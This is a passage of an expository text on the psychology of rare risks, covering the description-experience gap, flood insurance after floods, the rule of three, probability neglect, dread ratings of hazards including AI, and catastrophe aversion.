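### How large the gap is

Wulff and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. They counted how often people chose as if they gave the rare event less weight, and found this 9.7 percentage points more common after experience than after description. They also counted how many choices matched the 1992 version of prospect theory, which overweights small probabilities. Choices from experience matched it 13.4 percentage points less often than choices from description.

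The gap averaged 20.2 points when one option was certain, but only about 7.5 when both were risky. One reason may be that two risky options can each include an unlikely outcome, and neglecting both may leave the choice unchanged. The gap was wider for rarer events when one option was certain, and it narrowed as participants worked through more problems. Paying participants for their choices had no detectable effect.

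When researchers reduced or removed sampling error, the average remaining gap was 14.8 points, with individual results from 3.5 to 26.1. This average and the 9.7-point average come from different sets of experiments, so we can't conclude that better information widens the gap, or subtract one average from the other to find out how much of the gap sampling error causes.

Wulff's team also looked for cases in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequencies. Six problems had enough of these cases to analyze, and the gap remained in five. The team concluded that small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

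The evidence is less clear on whether experience reverses the weighting curve. The review lists 32 analyses that tried to estimate how people weight probabilities learned from experience. Twelve found that people underweighted rare events, and 14 found that they overweighted them. Most of the others found weaker overweighting or were inconclusive. Perhaps people often overweight small chances they learn about from experience, but less than they overweight those they read about.

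Sampling error would be enough to explain widespread neglect of a 1 in 1,000 disaster, since most people will never have seen one. The other causes matter more for choosing a remedy. For example, people may stop heeding even an accurate flood map after a few dry years if they decide by recalling recent years.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also choose differently when they see past outcomes instead of stated probabilities. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices, presented either as stated probabilities or as lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes. With lists, conversational models chose the option with the higher expected payoff much less consistently. Leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, changed only modestly, but smaller open models often changed a lot, even if they had been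 trained to reason. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing expected payoff when they saw lists. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning brings models closer to maximizing expected payoff, but they tested only stated probabilities. Sampling error may explain part of the gap between lists and stated probabilities, since a list of 20 outcomes has a 12% chance of containing no instance of a 10% event. Ge and colleagues used only three basic problems and no probability below 10%, so we can infer little from their results about how a model would treat a very rare disaster.

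### Insurance purchases after a flood

Flood insurance records show how people learn from rare events outside the laboratory. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher compared the number of policies in communities across the United States before and after large regional floods. In the year after a flood, the number of policies in the affected communities rose by about 9%, then declined steadily over the following years to its original level.

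If good records already exist, a new flood usually adds little information about the long-run risk to a house. Suppose a town has had one flood in 100 years and then has another. A resident who uses the whole record raises her estimate of the yearly chance from 1% to about 2%, and ten years later it is still about 1.8%. A neighbor who considers only the last ten years raises his estimate from zero to 10%, and it returns to zero once the flood is more than ten years old. Purchases rise and fall more like the neighbor's estimate. Gallagher likewise concluded that the data best fit a model in which people update their beliefs sensibly but forget past floods or never knew about them.

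Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as ones that had. Federal rules require some recipients of disaster aid to buy flood insurance. That requirement probably accounts for some of the increase in flooded communities, but it can't explain the increase in those that stayed dry.

The study can't show whether people changed their estimate of the probability or just started thinking about floods again. The number of policies would rise and fall the same way if residents always believed the risk was 1% but paid attention to it only when floods were in the news. A jump in purchases also doesn't show that people were overreacting. Many households in the high-risk zones are uninsured, so a flood may prompt some of them to buy insurance that would have been sensible all along.

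### What a clean record proves

Someone who has lived by a river for 30 years without a flood may feel that her house is safe. To find out what her record shows, we can ask how high the yearly chance could be before 30 dry years would be surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest probability that passes this test solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

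When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This is an upper 95% bound on the probability, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

For 30 dry years, the bound is 3/30, or 10% a year. Her record is therefore compatible with a risk ten times the 1% a year that marks the edge of a US high-risk zone. She would need about 300 dry years to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

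The bound shows only which probabilities the record makes implausible. It doesn't make a flood risk near 10% likely, and other evidence may support a much lower figure. Suppose a surveyor thinks yearly chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely. The chance of 30 dry years is 74% at the higher risk and 97% at the lower one. After learning of the dry years, the surveyor should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to only about 57%, because the owner's 30 years of experience hardly help to distinguish between two risks that differ by a factor of ten.

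The rule also requires that the trials be independent and that the probability stay the same. If 1,000 houses along one river stay dry for a year, they provide little more evidence than one house would, because a single storm could flood them all. The bound of 3 in 1,000 therefore doesn't hold. And if a developer paves over the fields upstream, the owner's 30 dry years were trials of a different risk, so the rule gives no bound on the new one. She would need some other reason to think the old record still applies, such as a study of how the water now drains.

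Both problems affect the argument that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it has not caused one so far. If we count each of the four years or so since chatbots came into wide use as a trial, the exact 95% upper bound is 53% a year, which rules out very little. If we instead count every conversation with a chatbot, the bound becomes tiny, but those conversations are not independent trials of the danger that worries forecasters. Much of their concern is about future systems that are more capable and act with less supervision, and we have no trials of those. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability, we would expect a clean record until systems reach that level. The record is still evidence against the view that the systems of the past few years would probably kill large numbers of people.

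## Emotion and insensitivity to probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotions often lead people to respond to how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to its probability. For example, a couple who have never seen a flood may become afraid of one after watching footage of a flooded town. They may just have stopped thinking about how likely a flood is, without coming to believe that their own house is more likely to flood.

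People who show probability neglect pay little attention to how likely a danger is, though they may worry about the danger itself constantly. Sunstein claims that probability matters much less than standard theory implies, not that it stops mattering altogether.

Probability neglect also differs from overweighting. Under the 1992 weighting formula, a 1 in 100,000 chance gets about five times the weight of a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Someone who neglects probability entirely gives both the same weight. If a new dam made a flood ten times less likely, a person who overweights small chances would pay less for flood insurance, but a person who neglects probability would pay the same as before.

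Fear can also accompany overestimation, since people tend to judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind. Sunstein distinguishes this from probability neglect, in which a person may know the correct probability but not use it. He concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

### Insensitivity without strong emotion

People often respond the same way to very different small probabilities, even when nobody has tried to frighten them. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks. Most people can't tell whether 1 in 100,000 is a large risk, so they may have thought "small" in every case.

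People often neglect differences in probability even when they see several risks together. In a survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, more than 40% of respondents would pay the same amount to reduce a risk of death, even when the probabilities differed greatly. In a later study by Jones-Lee's team, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

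These were survey questions, and Sunstein notes that prices in real markets could be more sensitive to probability, because some customers will notice the differences. Still, several teams have found weak responses to small probabilities in surveys about road safety, food and insurance, so the evidence for this kind of insensitivity is strong. But it doesn't show that emotion is responsible, which would require evidence that probability matters less when an outcome is upsetting than when it is dull.

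### Electric shocks and lost money

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some people to imagine an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one with a chance of losing $20. Everyone then stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. The table shows the medians that Sunstein reports.

| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance | Second price divided by first |
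|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

People can easily tell 1% from 99%, so unfamiliar numbers can't explain the result for shocks. Ordinary overweighting can't explain it either, because the 1992 formula gives a 99% chance about 24 times the weight of a 1% chance. That is fairly close to the ratio for money but far from the ratio for shocks. If avoiding a certain shock is worth about $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents in proportion to the probability, but people would pay about $7.

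The amounts were hypothetical, and a different group of people answered each version. People also have little idea how much to pay to avoid a shock, whereas they can easily work out 1% of $20.

### Sunstein's cancer-risk experiment

Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Half the students also read a description of the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, a disease that "eats away at the internal organs of the body". Each student saw one of four versions. The table gives the mean answers, with medians in parentheses.

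| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

Making the risk ten times larger raised the mean by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. With the vivid description, the median didn't change. Sunstein predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 students.

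In dollars, the two increases are much closer. The larger risk raised the mean by about $123 with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one. The evidence for an effect of emotion therefore depends on comparing percentages. The answer sheet may also have hidden some sensitivity to probability, because its highest option was "$800 or more". A student who would pay $100 to eliminate the smaller risk should pay roughly $1,000 to eliminate the larger one, but could not indicate that amount. This limit would matter more for students who had read the vivid description, since they tended to give higher amounts.

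The experiment better supports a general insensitivity to probability. Across both descriptions, students would pay only about twice as much when the risk was ten times higher, and the difference in payment was statistically significant. With the plain description, the means imply that preventing one case of cancer is worth $71 million when the risk is 1 in a million, but only $19 million when it is 1 in 100,000.

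Sunstein also cites experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, who compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, which doesn't. People responded the same way to nuclear waste whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The difference in outrage affected responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. That figure is so large partly because the size of the risk had so little effect on people's answers.

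### Feelings about an imagined outcome

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) offers the leading explanation. It proposes that people evaluate a risk in two ways at once. They judge it by how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and they react to it with an immediate feeling, such as fear, which arises largely from picturing the outcome. When the judgment and the feeling conflict, the feeling often determines what people do.

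A mental image doesn't include a probability. Someone who imagines winning the lottery pictures much the same scene whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, so she feels similar excitement. She would picture a different scene if the prize were $10,000 instead of $10 million. This suggests that feelings depend much more on the size and vividness of an outcome than on its odds.

A simple sum illustrates the idea. Suppose that the price someone will pay to avoid a risk is

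price = F + C × p,

where F is a fixed amount that she pays because the outcome frightens her, C is how much she thinks avoiding it for certain is worth when she calculates, and p is its probability. The medians for the shock fit this sum if F is $6.97 and C is $3.06. For the $20 loss, F is $0.83 and C is $17.35. With two prices and two unknowns, some values will always fit, so this is not a test of the theory. It does show what the theory implies. Cutting the chance of a shock from 1% to one in a million would lower the price by only about 3 cents, and the price would fall to zero only if the chance disappeared.

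Loewenstein and colleagues support their account with laboratory studies of people waiting for electric shocks. Researchers told participants how likely a shock was and how strong it would be, then measured their heart rate and sweating during a countdown. Stronger shocks caused more arousal, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero.

These studies are good evidence about feelings, but feelings don't always determine choices. When Weber and Hsee asked people to price risky investments, the probabilities affected the prices much more than they affected how worried people said they were. People seem to have calculated the prices despite their feelings.

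### The kiss study and its replication

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested pleasant outcomes. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When people could have either prize for certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize they chose, 70% preferred the kiss.

Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory allows this reversal. Both multiply the value of each prize by a weight that depends only on its probability. The two prizes always have the same probability, so they get the same weight, and people should prefer the same prize at 1% as they do when it is certain. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight also depends on how much emotion the outcome arouses.

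*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the study with 7,218 people and did not find the effect. In the replication, 51% of people chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% chose it when the chance was 1%, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The effect was −0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 in the original. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to −0.03, which excludes even a small average effect of the predicted kind. People were split almost evenly between the prizes, so their choices had plenty of room to shift.

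The replication didn't test the electric shocks, and fear may work differently from pleasant anticipation. But its failure is a good reason to be cautious about the shock result, which comes from the same paper. FORRT's database of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the experiments in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*.

A related finding has held up better. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2021) confirmed in two large studies that people who learn a technology is riskier also judge it less beneficial. This fits the idea that an overall good or bad feeling affects both judgments, but it doesn't show that emotion makes people ignore probabilities.

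### Do people distort probabilities or stop using them?

Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that emotion bends the weighting curve more sharply, so people still use probabilities but distort them more. Sunstein's account suggests that some people stop using probabilities. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) looked for evidence of this in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, with three studies of students in Basel.

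In the first study, 40 students said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug. They then chose between drugs that might have these side effects, and between gambles in which they might lose the same sums of money. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. Her expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so she should choose the second drug. If she ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome, a strategy called the minimax rule, she will choose the first.

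Students switched options 46% of the time when side effects replaced the equivalent sums of money. The minimax rule best described the choices of 5% of the students when they chose between money losses and 45% when they chose between side effects. A second study, with 80 students and pleasant hotel extras such as a sea view, found a similar but smaller change.

The third study hid the information behind boxes on a screen, and 96 students clicked on the boxes they wanted to see. When money was at stake, they looked at probabilities and outcomes equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. When the choice involved side effects, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. They evidently paid less attention to the probabilities of side effects, but most can't have ignored them from the start.

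Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, then gave 82 students enough choices to compare the two explanations for each person. When money was at stake, prospect theory best described about 77 of them. For side effects, it best described about 25, while the minimax rule best described about 22. Neither did better than random guessing for the other 35. So emotional outcomes may lead some people to stop using probabilities, but this was not the typical response, and we don't know how the 35 students made their choices.

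Severe distortion is also hard to distinguish from neglect. Using the average values that Suter and colleagues fitted to side effects, a weighting curve gives a 1% chance a weight of about 54% and a 99% chance a weight of about 96%. For money, the weights are about 15% and 94%. The two explanations' predictions would differ more clearly for very rare events. If we extend the side-effect curve, a 1 in 100,000 chance gets about twice the weight of a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, whereas the minimax rule treats them the same. But the experiment tested no probabilities below about 0.3%.

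The psychologists Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov had objected that such studies describe money in numbers and emotional outcomes in words, which are harder to combine with probabilities. Suter and colleagues therefore showed half the students their own prices next to the side effects. This made no detectable difference, which weakens the objection. Students were also less sensitive to probability when a money loss was more upsetting, but the more upsetting losses were much larger, so the size of the loss could be the cause.

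All of these choices were hypothetical, and the participants in both papers were students at one university. The amount a student says she would pay to avoid insomnia may also be a poor measure of how much she minds it. Together with the shock medians and Sunstein's experiment, these results make it plausible that emotion reduces sensitivity to probability, but the studies are few and small.

### Outcomes that call up no image

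If fear comes from a mental image, people should have little fear of a danger they can't easily picture, however likely it is. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest this helps explain why flood insurance is hard to sell even with large subsidies. Terrorism, which people picture easily, helps sell flight insurance.

The absence of fear doesn't fully explain why people ignore floods, though. In the sum above, a couple with no image of a flood would have an F of zero, but they would still pay the expected loss, C × p, of $200. They will pay nothing only if they don't calculate at all. So the explanation also has to assume that people usually need to feel some worry before they will consider a risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein similarly speculated in 1980 that people insure against unlikely losses to the extent that those losses worry them.

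The 1978 survey of homeowners offers some support. People who had been through a flood or earthquake, or knew someone who had, were more likely to have insurance. This was true even among people with the same expectations of a future disaster, so a higher estimate of the risk can't be the whole reason. Vivid memories could also play a part, but people who know a flood victim may also have heard more about insurance.

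In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein therefore proposes drawing people's attention to the worst case when they are neglecting a serious danger. But fear can also make people avoid the subject. Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer, some more frightening than others. The most frightening film led people to smoke less but made them less willing to have a chest X-ray.

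## Dread and catastrophic potential in risk perception

The experiments on shocks and side effects compared a few upsetting outcomes with losses of money. Other psychologists have compared dozens of real hazards to find out what the most frightening ones have in common. They ask people to rate each hazard on the same scales and look for patterns in the ratings, an approach called the psychometric paradigm.

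Their best-known finding is that people tend to rate dread risks as very risky even when those risks kill few people in a typical year. Dread risks are those that people see as uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. This last quality is called catastrophic potential.

### From nine scales to two factors

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published the first major study of this kind in 1978. They asked 76 people in Oregon from the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. Participants rated whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills one person or many at a time, and whether it is new. They also rated how quickly death follows, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, how much dread the risk arouses, how well scientists understand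 it, and how well the people exposed understand it.

The researchers averaged the ratings and looked at which scales rose and fell together across the 30 hazards. Factor analysis replaces a group of related scales with one combined score, called a factor. A scale's loading is its correlation with the factor. The size of the loading, ignoring its sign, shows how strong the link is.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Loadings on the dread factor were 0.90 for dread itself, 0.88 for lack of control, 0.85 for catastrophic potential, 0.67 for fatality and 0.65 for involuntariness. A second factor, unfamiliarity, mainly combined newness, delayed effects and poor knowledge of the risk. Together the two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings.

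The table gives some of the average ratings from 2013. The scales run from 1 to 7, except for perceived risk, where each person gave the least risky of the 30 items a score of 10.

| Rating | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Personal control | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
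| Likely to be fatal | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Perceived risk | 64 | 34 | 50 | 20 |

People rated nuclear power as almost twice as risky as aviation, even though the two have similar scores on most of the dread scales. They also rated aviation as less risky than motor vehicles. Dread matters, but it doesn't determine the ratings by itself.

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic presented a map of 81 hazards based on 18 characteristics. Nuclear reactor accidents were near the extreme on dread and scored high on unfamiliarity. By 2013, nuclear power ranked only tenth out of 30 on unfamiliarity, though it was still the most dreaded item.

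The effect of unfamiliarity is less clear than its place on the map suggests. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people judged hazards with a high score on this factor to be less risky. When they analyzed the nine scales separately, newness was associated with higher perceived risk, but poor knowledge among the people exposed was associated with lower perceived risk. The factor may therefore combine characteristics that have opposite effects, though estimates for nine overlapping scales are unreliable with only 30 hazards.

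### Dread and demands for regulation

*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) reports that people wanted larger reductions in risk and stricter regulation for hazards with higher dread scores. Across 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated at 0.81 with the desired reduction.

Experts' ratings, by contrast, closely matched estimates of annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, according to *Rating the Risks*. Members of the League and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, but the experts ranked it much lower.

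Part of the disagreement was about the worst case. Almost 40% of the respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in any year. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because respondents may have included later deaths from cancer. We also can't tell from the answers how likely people thought a disastrous year was, so we can't use them to judge whether people were overweighting its probability too.

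The link between perceived risk and the desire for more safety was much weaker in 2013 than in the 1978 study. The 1978 study found correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in its two groups of participants. Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest, but on average considered the current level of risk about right.

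This measure seems to have been noisy, though. The average answers also implied that skiing should be at least seven times safer while smoking was roughly acceptable, which suggests that a few extreme answers skewed the averages. The later result is a reason to doubt that dread reliably leads to demands for regulation, but it is too weak to rule out a connection.

### What averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric method explains people's views much less well than it appears to. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* estimates that the method explains only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, and calls its apparent success a "statistical illusion" that comes from analyzing averages.

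Averaging people's ratings can increase the share of variation that dread explains, even if nobody's opinions change. Suppose that differences in dread contribute 1 unit of variance (a measure of how spread out the ratings are) to each person's ratings of 30 hazards, and that personal quirks contribute 4. Dread then explains 1/5, or 20%, of the variation in one person's ratings. If we average the ratings of 75 people, the quirks mostly cancel out and contribute only 4/75 of a unit, so dread explains about 95% of the variation in the averages.

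Slovic and colleagues looked for the same relationships among individuals, checking whether those of 95 people who saw more catastrophic potential in a given hazard also rated it as riskier. The average correlation was 0.11. For nuclear power it was above 0.3, but even a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation. They attributed the low correlations partly to careless answers and to people using the scales differently, both of which averaging reduces.

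Critics and defenders were also partly answering different questions. The original studies addressed why people consider nuclear power riskier than cycling, while most studies of individuals addressed why one person considers nuclear power riskier than another person does. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*, a study in Santiago, Chile, separated the effect of using individual ratings instead of averages from the effect of comparing people instead of hazards. Each change reduced the factors' explanatory power by a similar amount. Sjöberg's criticism is therefore right about averages, but the 20% figure probably understates how well dread explains one person's ranking of different hazards.

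Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, explains perceived risk by a person's attitude to a technology, general sensitivity to risk and specific fears, and reports that these explain well over 30–40% of the variation. This is a better fit, but partly because these factors are close to perceived risk itself. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will probably call it risky, and we still need to know why she dislikes it.

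A much larger study supports the importance of dread but not the division into two factors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks on the nine scales. These ratings predicted about 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. The first factor resembled dread, but it also included some of the newness and lack of knowledge that earlier studies assigned to unfamiliarity. The second factor explained little more than the third, fourth or fifth.

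### Ratings of artificial intelligence

AI was one of the 1,004 risks, but the study analyzed the set as a whole, not AI's place in it. Other recent studies have applied the psychometric paradigm to AI more directly, usually with only some of its scales.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed about 1,100 people in Germany on 71 statements about what AI might do, on subjects from medical care to warfare. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. Risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the variation in the average overall ratings, while expected likelihood had no significant effect. This resembles probability neglect, but people may reasonably have been judging how good a development would be if it happened. Sjöberg's objection also applies, because the 96% figure describes averages rather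 than individual people's judgments.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) compared the public's ratings with those of 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. In their overall judgments, the experts gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it about half as much.

We can't tell from these ratings where people would place AI on a map of dread and unfamiliarity. A person could rate AI as risky because she expects to lose her job, without thinking of it as deadly. We also can't tell whether dread would predict support for regulating AI, since people's overall judgment of AI's value is different from their opinion about policy.

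A single position for AI on the usual risk scales might not mean much. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* points out that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. They may also react to a new danger according to what it reminds them of. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on those scales were very different. Someone who compares AI with a spreadsheet and someone who compares it with a nuclear weapon could rate it as equally new and still disagree about its dangers.

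### One hundred deaths at once

If catastrophic potential makes a hazard seem riskier, people might be expected to consider 100 deaths in one accident worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. Risk analysts have often modeled this as

harm = N^a,

where N is the number of people killed in one accident. If a is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If a is 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 251 separate deaths, which is an example of catastrophe aversion. If a is 0.8, it counts as much as only 40.

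Some regulators have adopted catastrophe aversion as policy. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites allow up to a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 or more people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 100 or more. The limit is 100 times stricter for a death toll 10 times higher.

The public doesn't clearly share this preference. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes surveyed people about safety on the London Underground in the 1990s and found that they didn't generally consider deaths in one large accident worse than the same number in separate accidents. Respondents still valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the roads. They seem to have cared about features such as passengers' lack of control rather than how many people died together.

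Slovic and colleagues doubted that any simple function of the number of deaths could describe how the public reacts to an accident. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents, some of which suggested that a hazard was more dangerous than anyone had thought. For example, a crash caused by a badly designed steering system suggests that every car of that model is dangerous, while a bus skidding on ice reveals little about other buses. The number of deaths affected how much suffering the women attributed to an accident, but it was unrelated to how worried they would be or how much effort they thought society should make to prevent another one. Those answers depended more on what the accident revealed about the hazard.

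In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards by how much of a warning an accident that killed one or two people would provide. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with dread and unfamiliarity combined. This result helps explain why the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to much stricter regulation even though it killed nobody immediately.

Such a reaction can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a type of reactor has a 95% chance of averaging one serious accident per 100,000 years of operation, and a 5% chance of averaging one per 1,000 years. If the first accident comes after 500 years of combined operation, she should raise the probability of the higher rate from 5% to about 76%. Her estimate of the yearly risk per reactor then rises from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 1,300, even if the accident hurt no one.

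### Numbness to large numbers

Other experiments suggest that a is below 1, meaning that each additional death matters less as the total rises. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people to evaluate programs that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued a program more if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. They seemed to respond to the proportion of people saved, which may not be the same as feeling less for each additional victim.

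People also sometimes gamble with lives in a way that makes the worst outcome more likely. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. They could choose a program under which 400 would die for certain, or one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most (78%) chose the gamble. This choice can be explained if people count N deaths as N^a, with a below 1. If a is 0.8, the 400 certain deaths count as about 121 and the gamble as about 111.

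But when the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over the same gamble. Changing the description reversed the preference, so we can't use these answers to estimate a stable value of a.

Fairness can also conflict with avoiding catastrophes, as Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose two people each face an independent 50% chance of death. This seems fairer than a plan that is certain to kill one of them and spare the other, and the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. But the fairer plan has a 25% chance of killing both people, while the other has none.

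Overall, the evidence for a general aversion to large accidents is weak. People worry about hazards that could kill many at once, but this doesn't mean they give each death more weight when many people die together.

### Road deaths after September 11

Avoiding a dread risk can be harmful if the alternative is more dangerous. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, many Americans stopped flying, and some drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to estimate how many people died as a result.

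In a 2004 paper, Gerd Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each of the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same month over the previous five years. He estimated 353 additional road deaths, more than the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the analysis to a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,600.

The three-month figure is only about 3% of the road deaths that would normally occur in that time, so mild weather or a change in the economy could have produced a difference of this size. Garrick Blalock and colleagues allowed for weather and other influences in a 2009 analysis and estimated a larger effect, 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001.

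A rough calculation suggests that a switch from flying to driving can't explain all these deaths. Domestic passengers flew about 20 billion fewer miles in those three months than a year earlier. If every missing passenger had driven the same distance alone, at the average US rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 300 more people would have died. Many people stayed home or shared a car, and long trips are mostly on highways that are safer than average, so the switch probably caused far fewer deaths than that.

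In 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues suggested instead that stress had made people drive worse. They found that fatal crashes had risen mainly in the Northeast, close to the attacks, without a matching increase in driving. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 by comparing individual states. They found that driving and road deaths had increased most where people had more cars and highways available, while distance from New York mattered little. This supports the idea that some people switched to driving, but stress could still have caused some of the deaths.

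Some people may also have avoided planes for reasons other than dread, since airlines cut flights, security checks took longer and the economy was weak. Such attacks don't always have the same effect, either. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, Spaniards took fewer trains, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or road deaths.

People who switched from flying to driving because they feared another attack were probably making a mistake. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that attacks on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as dangerous as driving on rural interstate highways. It is uncertain exactly how many people died because of the switch, but driving clearly increased a traveler's own risk.

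### Is dread a bias?

If the only goal is to prevent as many deaths as possible, dread is a poor guide. A government that spends $100 million to prevent one expected death from a frightening hazard could prevent more deaths by spending the money on an ordinary hazard. Experts who rank hazards by annual deaths avoid this error.

But counting deaths also involves a choice of values. Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope proposed measuring a technology's risk by weighting deaths, illness and public concern, then adding up the results. When they applied the method to energy technologies, the ranking changed with the weights. Slovic and colleagues therefore call choosing a definition of risk "a political act" and say that scientists have no special authority to make that choice.

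Suppose one factory kills ten workers every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that kills 1,000 people in the town around it. Each causes ten expected deaths a year. The explosion could also overwhelm the hospital and leave children without any surviving relatives, and the residents may never have agreed to the risk. These are good reasons to consider the second factory worse, because they make the explosion worse than its death toll alone would suggest. They don't make it more likely, so someone who also raises the 1% estimate because of them counts the same concerns twice.

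If humanity went extinct, the most important loss missing from a death count may be all the people who would never be born. Dread may not reflect this loss. For a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% dying and everyone dying. Far more people saw extinction as uniquely bad when told to assume that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future.

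## The certainty effect and the appeal of zero risk

People often value removing the last of a risk more than an equal or larger reduction that leaves some risk behind. The certainty effect is the extra value people give to an outcome because it is certain rather than nearly certain. It can lead to zero-risk bias, a preference for eliminating one small risk over reducing total risk by a larger amount.

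### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In a version with dollars, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

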